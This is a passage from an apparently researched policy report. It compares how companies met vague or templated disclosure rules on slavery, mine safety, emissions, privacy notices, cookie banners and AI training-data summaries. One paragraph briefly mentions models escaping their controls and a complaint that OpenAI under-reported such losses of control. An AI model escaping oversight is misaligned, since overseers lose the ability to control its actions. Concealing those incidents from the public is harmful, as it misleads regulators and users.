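The remaining companies will also have to report less. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* lists the removal of planned standards for particular industries and broader rights to withhold information. Simmons & Simmons' *Omnibus I* explains that the new standards require fewer qualitative details. But the Commission also wanted to clarify provisions that people found unclear, according to *Omnibus package* by the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator.

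Companies that legislators exempt are not failing to comply, because they have no duty to report. The European case also provides little evidence about convergence, since companies under the old directive followed different frameworks and the detailed standards had barely been in use when the Commission proposed to cut them. It mainly illustrates thin compliance and the cost of fixing it. Detailed standards make it harder for companies to publish empty reports, but they are expensive to follow, which gives companies a reason to lobby against them. Britain's section 54 requires so little that its reporting duty has remained unchanged for more than ten years.

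Loosely worded mandates can still have an effect. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) compares countries before and after they made reporting on environmental, social and governance matters compulsory. Reports became more common and better, especially among companies with a poor record on those matters, and harmful incidents became less likely. Because the study compares having a mandate with having none, it does not isolate the effect of the wording.

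### When companies have to publish numbers

Two other reporting laws, which required specific figures, appear to have changed what companies did. One, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, requires listed companies that own American mines to include their safety citations and injuries in their financial reports. They must also make a separate filing whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration was already publishing this information on its website.

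Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these reports with mines whose owners did not. At the mines covered by the requirement, citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by 0.9 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an account from Christensen's own university. The likely reason is that investors had not been reading the agency's website. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a financial filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website.

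Other researchers have questioned whether investors care. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that coal companies' share prices did not react to their mandatory safety disclosures. That casts more doubt on the explanation for the fall in injuries than on the fall itself, since managers might improve safety because they expect investors to react. Karen Woody, a legal scholar, raised a different objection in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, pointing out that the law leaves out every mine whose owner is not registered with the SEC.

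In Britain, listed companies have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. It added up the emissions of each company's European plants, which outside verifiers checked for the EU's carbon market both before and after the law. The British companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly.

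Twenty-four companies is a small group, and the same law introduced other environmental reporting that may have contributed to the cut. Downar and colleagues could not rule out that companies moved some emissions to plants outside Europe, but they removed power stations from the sample because Britain introduced a separate carbon charge for them in the same year. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found a larger cut of about 16 per cent under the same law, but they relied partly on companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates.

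| | Mine safety | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must publish | Citations, injuries and danger orders | Total emissions and emissions relative to activity |
| Who had already checked or recorded the figures | Federal mine-safety agency | Accredited verifiers |
| Comparison group | Mines whose owners did not have to report | Listed companies in other EU countries |
| Main effect | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% | Emissions down about 8% |
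| Cost | Productivity down 0.9% | No significant change in gross margin |

These studies measure conduct, whereas most of the modern slavery studies measure the quality of a document. Neither compares a precise law with a vague one, so they don't prove that precision caused the improvement, but they do describe conditions in which a company would find it hard to comply only superficially. The British carbon law is itself vague about calculation, since it allows any "robust and accepted methods". But anyone could compare a company's total with the public figures for its plants, so the first companies to report had little chance to establish a misleading convention.

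### How far the comparison extends to AI

Non-compliance is easier to notice when a rule covers few companies. In 2018, the UK required thousands of companies to publish a slavery statement, but no official was responsible for checking whether they had, and the government kept no central register. By contrast, METR could read all twelve published AI safety frameworks and compare them line by line, and a large AI developer that published nothing would attract attention within days. The sustainability record therefore probably overstates the risk of non-compliance under SB 53. It is a better guide to AB 2013, which also covers small firms that nobody monitors.

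AI companies may also be more likely to converge than British farms were, because there are fewer of them. A vegetable grower might not know which competitors had published a slavery statement, let alone have read one. AI developers and their lawyers know who the leaders are, and Goodwin was calling the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries "guideposts" within about two weeks of the deadline. The fact that newcomers among the farms failed to learn from early filers is therefore weak evidence that AI companies will ignore each other.

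Investors drove much of the improvement among large British companies, and perhaps among American mines. They could also press AI developers for better safety frameworks, because a serious accident would cost investors money. They have less reason to ask for detailed training-data summaries, which might help copyright owners sue those developers. Many developers also have no publicly traded shares, so a mutual fund cannot punish them by selling. Business customers might press developers instead, as they may already do with the companies that score well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

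AI companies could make some of their disclosures as specific as an emissions total. A developer can count its training tokens, date its data collection and record how often a model escapes its controls. But AI has no equivalent of the mine inspector or the accredited verifier. California's complaint against OpenAI describes far more losses of control than the company had made public, and outsiders had no independent record to check the company's count against.

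Even an accurate count can mislead if some companies search harder than others. Louise Nicholls of the retailer Marks & Spencer told Ergon Associates that a worrying number of companies reported no risk of slavery, which she took to mean they were not looking carefully enough. To address this problem, CCLA gives companies credit for disclosing the cases they find. An AI developer that monitors thoroughly will likewise record more incidents than one that barely monitors, so a law that required developers to report only the number of incidents would make the developer that barely monitors look safer.

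## What happened to privacy notices?

US law has required banks to give customers privacy notices since July 2001. Most websites that serve Europeans have had to meet the notice and consent rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since May 2018. Both laws listed the topics a notice must cover but described how clear it must be only in general terms. In both cases officials eventually decided that common practice was not good enough, so the privacy record can be used to measure how long a low standard lasts, which is not yet possible with the AI record.

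### Bank notices before the official form

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to tell customers what personal information they collect and share, and to let them opt out of some of the sharing. The notice must be "clear and conspicuous". Federal agencies did not prescribe a format, but they published sample clauses that companies could copy and rely on.

The first privacy notices read like contracts. *Lost in the Fine Print* (Hochhauser, 2001) analysed 60 of them and found that they required the reading level of a third- or fourth-year college student. In the *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (Federal Register, 2009), the agencies reported that readers struggled to compare institutions even when their practices were identical. Some companies opened their notices with assurances that they valued privacy, which drew attention away from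 what they shared. *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation* (Sheng and Cranor, 2006) observed that large banks and credit card companies "minimally comply" with the law and use its exceptions to share data without offering customers a choice.

The notices' dense, defensive text is hard to attribute to the first companies to comply. Every institution faced the same deadline, and the notices differed widely in format, length and style. The institutions' lawyers probably arrived at this kind of text separately, because they all had the same reason to write it.

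In a comment to the agencies, sent with his article *The Surprising Virtues of the New Financial Privacy Law*, the law professor Peter Swire suggested a way to shorten the notices. He proposed that the agencies look for boilerplate already common in them and consider it for standard short wording. Adopting it would have given companies' wording official status. The agencies instead decided to test what consumers understood.

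### The model form

Six agencies began the research in 2004. Their consultants' report, published by the Office of Thrift Supervision (2006), set three goals for a new form: comprehension, comparability and compliance. Later that year, Congress ordered the agencies to produce a form.

In spring 2008, researchers showed notices from invented banks to about 1,000 people in five shopping malls. Mars Bank shared little information, Mercury Bank shared more, and Neptune Bank shared the most even after a customer had used every opt-out. Levy and Hastak (2008) compared four styles of notice: a table, a prose version of the table, a typical notice already in use, and a notice made from the agencies' sample clauses. People who saw the table did best overall, especially on difficult comparisons, while the typical notice did badly on every measure.

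People who read the sample clauses did well on simple tasks, partly because the clauses were short. But they were worse than people who saw the table at giving sound reasons for choosing a bank. Regulators had therefore protected companies for years for using wording that did not help customers choose. The agencies withdrew that protection for notices sent after 2010, despite industry groups' objections. They also conceded that most people probably understand little about information sharing after a brief look at any notice, including the table.

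The final form, published in December 2009, fits on two sides of paper. Its main feature is a table of up to seven reasons for sharing information, such as joint marketing with other financial companies. Beside each reason, the bank states whether it shares and whether the customer can limit the sharing. Nobody has to use the form, but it is a safe harbour for institutions that do, provided that they change it only as the instructions allow, according to CFPB's *Appendix to Part 1016*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over most of these rules.)

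### What the form made visible, and what it hid

Because the answers always appear in the same place, a computer can read them. In a 2016 study, Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and two colleagues searched for standardised notices from 19,329 institutions and found 6,191. About 100 institutions, or 2 per cent, said that customers could not limit sharing that the law entitles them to limit, according to Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies*. An earlier, smaller search had found 24 such institutions, some of which told the researchers that their notices misstated their actual practice. Nobody could have checked thousands of prose notices this way, but the method checks only what a notice says, so it would miss a bank that falsely answered "no" to sharing.

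The error rate later fell. In *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied 2,073 of the largest American banks and found that almost all of those required to offer an opt-out under the 1999 Act did so. The same banks did much worse under California's consumer privacy law, which specifies what a notice must contain but not its format. Of the 45 banks that acknowledged selling or sharing data as the law defines it, 22 did not provide the required opt-out. California's law is newer and the sample is small, so the lack of a set format may not explain the whole difference. Frequent inspections don't explain the high compliance with the 1999 Act, since GAO's *Consumer Privacy* (2020) found that federal regulators had not routinely examined compliance with its privacy rules from 2014 to 2018.

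The form also limits what a careful bank can tell its customers. The regulation lists 24 types of personal information that institutions might collect, but the form has room for only six, one of which must be the Social Security number. Of 60 institutions whose notices GAO reviewed, 12 listed only the examples that regulators had printed on the blank form, and 22 did the same when describing how they collected data. GAO's sample was not representative, but Cranor's much larger study found a similar pattern. GAO recommended updating the form, but the CFPB had not considered doing so because it had heard no complaints from industry or consumer groups.

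Meanwhile, banks had moved much of their business to websites and apps. The form covers only information connected with financial products, so a bank can truthfully answer "no" on it and still let advertisers track visitors to its website. Xian and colleagues found 1,860 banks whose forms said they did not share information with unrelated companies for those companies' marketing. More than a quarter of them disclosed related sharing in another policy. Of the banks with the form and at least one other policy, 505 (55.2 per cent) answered "no" for at least one marketing purpose on the form but disclosed related sharing elsewhere. Many of these banks broke no law, but a customer who read only the official form would be misled.

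### The GDPR made notices longer

The GDPR requires companies to explain their use of personal data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Like AB 2013, it combines an open term with a list of compulsory topics, including the purposes of the processing, its legal basis, who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. Covering every topic properly makes a notice less concise. A lawyer who has to choose will usually prefer to be complete, because an official can spot a missing topic more easily than an unclear sentence.

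Unlike AB 2013, the GDPR carries large penalties, up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Regulators had issued 91 reported fines by January 2019, according to *Analyzing GDPR Compliance Through the Lens of Privacy Policy* (2019). By Calfee and Craswell's reasoning, penalties of that size should lead companies to do more to comply.

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2018) compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies with their earlier versions. The new policies were considerably longer, covered more data practices and met more of the seven legal requirements tested. In a test with 470 people, users also preferred the look of the new policies on EU websites. But many policies still failed key requirements, and some that covered more topics had become less specific about them. A developer could similarly address all twelve items in AB 2013 but answer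 only in general terms.

The law also changed how many sites published privacy information at all. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2018) examined popular websites across the EU and found that 84.5 per cent now had a privacy policy. The share with a cookie banner rose from 46.1 per cent in January 2018 to 62.1 per cent after the GDPR took effect. These pop-ups tell visitors about cookies, small files that can track them from site to site, and may ask for consent. Yet only 37 sites asked for explicit consent before setting any cookies.

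### How banner software spread a reading of the law

Under EU law, consent to tracking must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, turned this into three minimum conditions that a computer could check. A visitor had to take a clear action to consent, rejecting all tracking had to take no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. In September 2019 they checked 680 websites that used banner software from one of five vendors, all among the 10,000 most visited in Britain. Only 11.8 per cent met all three conditions.

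| Vendor | Sites | Required a clear action | Had boxes ticked in advance | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantCast | 279 | 279 | 90 | 73 |
| OneTrust | 165 | 47 | 108 | 3 |
| Cookiebot | 85 | 45 | 64 | 2 |
| Crownpeak | 83 | 46 | 67 | 0 |
| TrustArc | 68 | 42 | 53 | 2 |
| All | 680 | 459 | 382 | 80 |

Half of the sites had no "reject all" button. Some counted scrolling down the page, or simply visiting the site, as consent. The true rate of compliance was probably lower than 11.8 per cent, because Nouwens and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were adequate or whether one button was more prominent than the other.

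Other samples looked no better. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual inspection of 300 news sites, 297 of which used dark patterns (designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make).

Such designs helped websites obtain consent. Nouwens and colleagues showed different banners to 40 people in the United States as they browsed normally. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and mostly made up of students or graduates, but an effect of that size gives any site that sells advertising a strong reason to leave the button out.

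Vendors made this easy, because a website owner who buys banner software does not have to read the GDPR or a competitor's banner. The owner opens a set-up program and picks from a menu of designs that the vendor has judged acceptable to offer. Nouwens and colleagues found that popular set-up programs still offered implied consent to clients who had said their banner was for visitors in the EU, where implied consent is invalid. One vendor's decision could therefore affect thousands of sites, and their banners would look alike even if no site had copied another.

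The differences between vendors in the table support this account. Every QuantCast site required a clear action, while fewer than a third of OneTrust sites did. Four of the five vendors had at least some clients that met the minimum, so their software did not force websites to break the law. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell how much the vendors had encouraged poor settings and how much the websites had chosen them.

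A similar supplier may emerge for AI developers. Law firms already offer templates for AB 2013, and Tyler Johnston found that a chatbot could draft a vague summary from the statute's text alone. If small developers come to rely on one compliance product, its default answers could shape the meaning of AB 2013 more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's filings.

### When officials raised the standard

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had helped create the low standard for banners. In 2013 it advised websites that they could treat continued browsing as consent. It withdrew that advice in July 2019 but gave sites until the end of March 2021 to adapt to its new guidance. Companies that relied on implied consent in France had followed the regulator's own interpretation of the law for years, so they are harder to blame than companies that ignored a clear rule.

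The CNIL adopted its best-known decisions about cookie banners on 31 December 2021 and announced them in January 2022. It fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. On Facebook, the button for refusing was at the bottom of a second window and was labelled "Accept Cookies". The CNIL gave both companies three months to change their banners in France, after which each would owe €100,000 per day of delay. *Cookiescanner* (2023), a study of software for checking banners, cites the Google fine as an example of the penalty a site can face for hiding the option to refuse behind another button.

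In April 2022 Google announced a cookie banner with equally prominent "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons. The banner appeared first on YouTube in France, and Google promised the same design for the rest of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. The French order thus affected people whom the CNIL had no power to protect. Facebook also introduced a direct way to refuse optional cookies. Both companies were under threat of daily penalties, so we cannot infer from their behaviour whether smaller websites followed.

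Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised the standard for written notices. In September 2021, it announced a €225 million fine against WhatsApp for failing to explain properly how it used the data of its users and of other people whose phone numbers those users had uploaded. The commission had first proposed a fine of no more than €50 million, but the board of European regulators required it to reconsider. The decision also made the vague rule more specific by requiring a notice to connect each purpose with the data used for it and the legal basis relied on, so that a reader can work out what happens to a particular piece of information. Separate general lists of purposes and data types are not enough.

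WhatsApp contested the decision in court, but that November it published a longer, more detailed European notice and told users that its handling of their data had not changed. The company evidently could have provided that detail from the start.

How long the low standard lasted depends on where one starts counting.

| Practice | Duty began | Official response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense bank notices | July 2001 | Model form, December 2009 | 8 years 5 months |
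| WhatsApp's general notice | May 2018 | Irish decision, September 2021 | 3 years 3 months |
| Banners that made refusal harder | May 2018 | French decisions, December 2021 | 3 years 7 months |

The last figure is probably too low for banners. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that valid consent had required a positive action even before the GDPR, and Nouwens and colleagues date that requirement to 2012. They also cite a four-year study of the older cookie rules, which found that 49 per cent of websites set cookies before receiving consent and that the share breaking the rules stayed constant. If we count from 2012, the low standard for banners lasted almost ten years.

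In January 2019, however, eight months after the GDPR took effect, the CNIL fined Google €50 million, partly because it had scattered essential information about personalised advertising across several documents and described its purposes too vaguely. WhatsApp still kept a notice with similar faults for more than two years. One large, public fine against one of the best-known companies in the world therefore did not change the standard for everyone.

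### Does an open standard produce only paperwork?

Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that privacy law is undergoing legal endogeneity, with symbols of compliance replacing protection. Companies appoint privacy officers, run training courses, complete impact assessments and document this work. Software vendors sell tools that turn the law's requirements into a checklist. Regulators and courts may then accept the paperwork as evidence that a company protects its users.

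For example, a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to hire an outside assessor of its privacy programme. The assessor, the accountancy firm PwC, reported in 2017 that the programme's controls were working effectively. During the two years that report covered, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on Facebook users.

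Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers said their work went beyond obtaining formal consent to protecting customers' trust and meeting their expectations. They attributed this especially to state laws that made companies announce data breaches and to the FTC's power to punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them in advance.

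On this account, the open term helped. Because privacy officers could not tell exactly where the FTC would draw the line, they could argue that privacy staff should be involved early in product design and that senior managers should listen to them. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the interviews to four European countries. They found the strongest internal practices in the United States and Germany, while companies in France and Spain, working under detailed rules, concentrated more on satisfying their regulators' formal requirements.

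The nine officers were leaders in their field describing their own work, so their accounts are better evidence of what is possible under an open standard than of what is typical. Waldman tested how far their influence reached by interviewing engineers and other lower-ranking staff, as well as lawyers who drafted privacy notices. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that many engineers had a narrow idea of privacy, often limited to security or notice, and that it barely affected their designs. Both accounts can be true of the same company, because a chief privacy officer may build a serious programme that never reaches the people writing the code.

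The two sides also measure different things. The banner studies examine what a visitor sees, while Bamberger and Mulligan examined decisions inside companies. A poor notice can still be useful inside a company. Swire argued that preparing the much-criticised bank notices forced institutions to find out what they did with customers' data, and that some discovered they had been wrong about it. An AI developer that has to write a training-data summary may likewise compile its first full inventory of datasets, even if it publishes only two vague paragraphs.

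Bamberger and Mulligan's argument depends on companies expecting the regulator to act. The FTC had brought enough cases to make companies worry about its vague standard, but AB 2013 has no comparable history of enforcement. California's suit against OpenAI comes closer to the conditions they described, because it relies on a broad ban on unfair and deceptive conduct, and no company can be sure in advance what that ban covers.

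## Which ways of drafting a disclosure rule hold up against minimal compliance?

OpenAI and Google have each described their training data under both California's AB 2013, which leaves the format to the developer, and the EU's AI Act, which prescribes an official template. Comparing their answers under the two laws is the closest we can get to testing whether drafting makes a difference.

### The EU template

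The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out nine days before the duty to publish these summaries took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer must publish a summary for each model by the day the model goes on the EU market. It can use one summary for several models only if their separate summaries would be identical.

The developer ticks one of three bands for the amount of each kind of data. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The developer must also name and link to every "large" public dataset, one that supplies more than 3 per cent of the public data of any one kind, such as text or images. For web pages it collected itself, it must name its crawlers, give the months of collection, and list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content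 taken. Small companies need list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Other fields require much less. For data licensed from rights holders, a developer only has to state that it has such licences and tick the kinds of data they cover, because the licensors already know about the deals. Developers don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They also don't have to list individual works, which the Commission thought would go beyond a "summary".

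### The same companies under two laws

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is seven pages long, while its California disclosure is about 270 words. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google's size band in the table comes from Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an independent dataset of the filings.

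| Subject | OpenAI, California | OpenAI, EU | Google, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | "trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets named | None | Common Crawl | None |
| Web domains named | None | None, only kinds of site | None, only kinds of site |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | About 2018 to December 2025 for crawled data | No start date; "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 |
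| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, some of it from GPT-5.4 | Yes, from Gemini 3 models |
| User data | Users listed as a source | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | From Google products, including Gemini chats |

OpenAI disclosed more on the template. It named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its own crawler, GPTBot, and said it had used more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Google's EU summary improved less on its California statement, which covered everything from advertising to YouTube. The summary was limited to one family of models but still named no dataset or website.

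California got more disclosure than the EU on a few points. AB 2013 has items on copyright, personal information and the date of first use, while the EU template has no tick box for copyright or personal information and no field for first use. Google acknowledged in its California disclosure that some of its datasets include personal information, but in its EU summary it mentioned only data from its own users.

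The instructions for the template's most demanding field call for a list of domain names such as "example.com", but OpenAI and Google described only types of sites. OpenAI referred to "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", and Google to educational, government, legal and research sites. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that by 7 August 2026 no developer had named the websites it crawled.

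The Commission's drafting gave the companies some excuse. The field is headed "Summary of the most relevant domain names crawled", and the notice refers to a "summarised narrative form", which a lawyer could read as permission to describe the list without supplying it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, also reported doubts about whether the 10 per cent applied to each kind of content or to all content combined.

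The 3 per cent rule lets an outsider check one of OpenAI's answers without seeing its data. OpenAI ticked that it had used public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but the only large dataset it named was Common Crawl, for text. If that answer is complete, no public image dataset supplied more than 3 per cent of OpenAI's public image data, so it must have used at least 34 of them. The same applies to video and audio. OpenAI may have used that many, but a regulator could ask whether it did.

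Even a tick box did not guarantee a clear answer. In the template's yes-or-no field for commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked neither box and added a third, "Other". It also ticked "no" for data from user interactions with the model, GPT-5.5, then disclosed in the next field that ChatGPT conversations may have helped to train it. Both answers can be true, since nobody could chat with GPT-5.5 before OpenAI trained it, but someone who read only the first would be misled.

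### Late filings and other explanations

The large developers ignored the template for most of its first year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI and Google had instead put very brief descriptions in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* by the think tank Open Future. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries.

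Google and OpenAI filed their training-content summaries shortly before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Google's summary is dated 2 July, although Gemini 3 Pro had been on the market since November. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and had a summary by late June, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

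By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published something under California's AB 2013 within about two weeks of the deadline, even though the law has no penalty of its own. A few paragraphs of general prose are easy to write and fairly safe to publish. The EU template required details that companies had reasons to withhold, and the Commission had announced a year without enforcement. A stricter form can therefore reduce minimal compliance but increase non-compliance.

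Companies filled in some fields of the EU form properly and not others. They usually gave a tick, a date or a single name when the form called for one, but replaced long lists with prose. The same maximum fine applies to the whole form, so the design of each field, and the burden of answering it, probably accounts for the difference. The threat of fines may still explain better than the form does why the EU summaries are more detailed than the California ones. The EU summaries are also about six months newer and cover particular models, which may contribute to the extra detail.

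Other developers have given much fuller answers on the same form. By 2 December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had graded 64 summaries. Seven received A+ for usefulness, all from smaller developers such as the French start-up Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's six summaries and Anthropic's eight all received D+. Developers that train on openly licensed data lose little by naming it, which may explain part of the gap.

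The lab also listed 46 models whose summaries it could not find. Four were from IBM, the company with the highest score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The list is preliminary, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

### Defining what a disclosure covers

AB 2013 does not define "dataset", so a developer can describe all its training data as a single dataset. The template defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data" and forbids splitting one to get below the 3 per cent threshold. Under that definition, OpenAI had to name Common Crawl. But Common Crawl releases new versions regularly, and OpenAI did not state which it had used, so publishers cannot check whether their pages were included. Requiring developers to give the version as well as the name would add almost no work.

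A rule also has to define which models a summary covers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro summary listed seven related models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but AI Accountability Lab counts Flash-Lite among the models with no summary. OpenAI applied its description of GPT-5.5's data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which could include models it had not yet trained. It used the same phrase in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

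Separate summaries can be short, because the Commission lets a developer describe only the data it added to an earlier model. Developers may still prefer to group models. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to benefit from the 2027 deadline.

### Requiring figures in bands

Requiring developers to report a size band prevents answers such as "trillions of tokens" while keeping the exact figure private. Bands place very little burden on developers, but they are useful only if the boundaries separate the models that readers want to compare. Kieran Maynard found that six of eleven models were in the EU's top band for text, five in the middle band and none in the lowest. xAI's Grok 4.5 was in the same top band as an open model with only three billion parameters.

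The middle band covers a ten-thousand-fold range and the top band has no upper limit. The training data for Meta's Llama 3 had exceeded the highest boundary in 2024, before the Commission published it. Open Future's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024) had proposed a field for the total size of the training data. A compromise would be for developers to round the total to one significant figure, so that a developer with 23.7 trillion tokens would write "20 trillion". This rule would stay current as models grew and would not reveal the mix of sources.

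### Using a template

A template makes omissions easier to find. AI Accountability Lab could score each section of OpenAI's summary, and Maynard could turn many companies' answers into one dataset. The standard bank privacy form in the United States gave researchers the same advantage.

The EU template is a Word document, so a developer can add its own tick box or type a paragraph where a list belongs. An online form could prevent both, and the Commission has said it aims to provide one. The summaries are also hard to find because each company posts them on its own website. AI Accountability Lab found some only by accident. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website where every company files.

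### Making companies explain what is missing

A "comply or explain" rule lets a company depart from a requirement if it gives its reasons. The template includes a narrow version of this rule for models released before August 2025. If a developer cannot recover some information despite its best efforts, or could do so only at disproportionate cost, it must say what is missing and justify the omission.

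GPT-5.5 is too recent to qualify, but OpenAI still omitted the list of domains and wrote "N/A" in the optional comments box. If the form had required an explanation, OpenAI would have had to defend the omission or leave an obvious blank.

Experience with older laws is discouraging. For a decade, many American companies reported that they could not determine where their minerals came from, and Britain's modern slavery law lets a company state that it took no steps without saying why. A disclosure rule should require a company to identify the missing fact and describe what it did to obtain it, because otherwise the company can satisfy the rule with the same stock sentence every year.

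A rule can also require a reason for each redaction, as SB 53 does. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, whereas a developer can leave a source out of an AB 2013 summary without any sign of the omission. But a developer can probably meet SB 53's requirement by writing only "trade secret". A stricter clause would make the developer explain who could exploit the information and how. That explanation would take longer to write, and it would achieve little unless an official compared some of the reasons with the unredacted text.

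### Testing whether a reader can use the disclosure

A purpose test requires enough detail for a particular reader to perform a particular task. The AI Act has the beginnings of one in its introductory text, under which the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Blankvoort and colleagues turned such aims into 242 checks, divided between transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

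The lab gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary 68 per cent for transparency and 48 per cent for usefulness. The gap was wider in the section on web crawling, which scored 73 per cent for transparency and 24 per cent for usefulness, and in the section on public datasets, which scored 50 and 8 per cent. OpenAI was therefore much better at filling in the form than at giving readers information they could act on. However, the section on private datasets scored 100 per cent for usefulness without naming any datasets, perhaps because it contained so little that could fail the checks.

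The drafter must also decide whom the disclosure is for. The Commission wanted its template to serve copyright holders, people whose personal data developers had used, companies building on the models, researchers, and customers comparing products. Shen and colleagues show how much readers' needs can differ. A consumer who wants to avoid models trained on personal information needs only a description of the data. Someone checking whether a model was trained on their name must be able to query the dataset, and an auditor testing whether the data represent the population needs a large sample of the dataset or all of it.

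No single level of detail would be enough for all of them. The Commission recommended, but did not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they had scraped a particular domain. Neither OpenAI nor Google offered to do this in the summaries discussed here. A purpose test such as "enough for a copyright holder" is as open to interpretation as "high-level" unless an official or a judge applies it.

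### Standards that rise, and safe harbours

The EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for developers of general-purpose models, uses the phrase "state of the art", and California's SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices". Both standards depend on what developers do, so they can rise without new legislation as practice improves, but they can also stay low. Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU's AI Office is enforcing definitions that partly come from developers' own criteria.

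The level of such a standard depends on whose practice counts. If the best training-data summaries set it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to match Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. If only the leading commercial developers count, a summary graded D+ for usefulness is normal. An agency could settle whose practice counts by publishing examples of good practice every year. A developer with little to hide might then try to raise the standard, since matching it would burden its rivals.

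A safe harbour gives companies more certainty, encourages them to take part and saves legal fees, but once they qualify they gain no further legal protection by doing more. The EU template has a similar effect, even though the Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline" and invites developers to add detail in optional boxes. Google left every optional box blank, and OpenAI wrote "N/A" in seven of its ten.

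Even if companies disclose no more than a safe harbour requires, it does little harm if its standard is high enough. The sample clauses for American bank notices set a low standard, yet they protected the banks that used them for years. Legislators could keep weak formats from lasting that long by giving each safe harbour an expiry date, so that officials have to review the format before renewing it.

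### One item, drafted three ways

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets". The table compares that wording with three invented alternatives and shows the least informative answer that might comply with each.

| Approach | Wording | Thinnest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing text | "The sources or owners of the datasets" | "Public websites, partners and users." |
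| Threshold | Name and give the version of each dataset that supplied more than 3 per cent of the training text. List the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text. | "Common Crawl, March 2025", with a file of 1,000 domains and no commentary |
| Comply or explain | Name every source or owner. For each name withheld, give the kind of source, its share of the data and the reason. | "Names withheld as trade secrets: websites, 80 per cent; books, 5 per cent; other, 15 per cent." |
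| Purpose test | Give enough detail for a website's owner to find out whether the developer trained on material from the site. | "Assume that we trained on any public page that did not block our crawler." |

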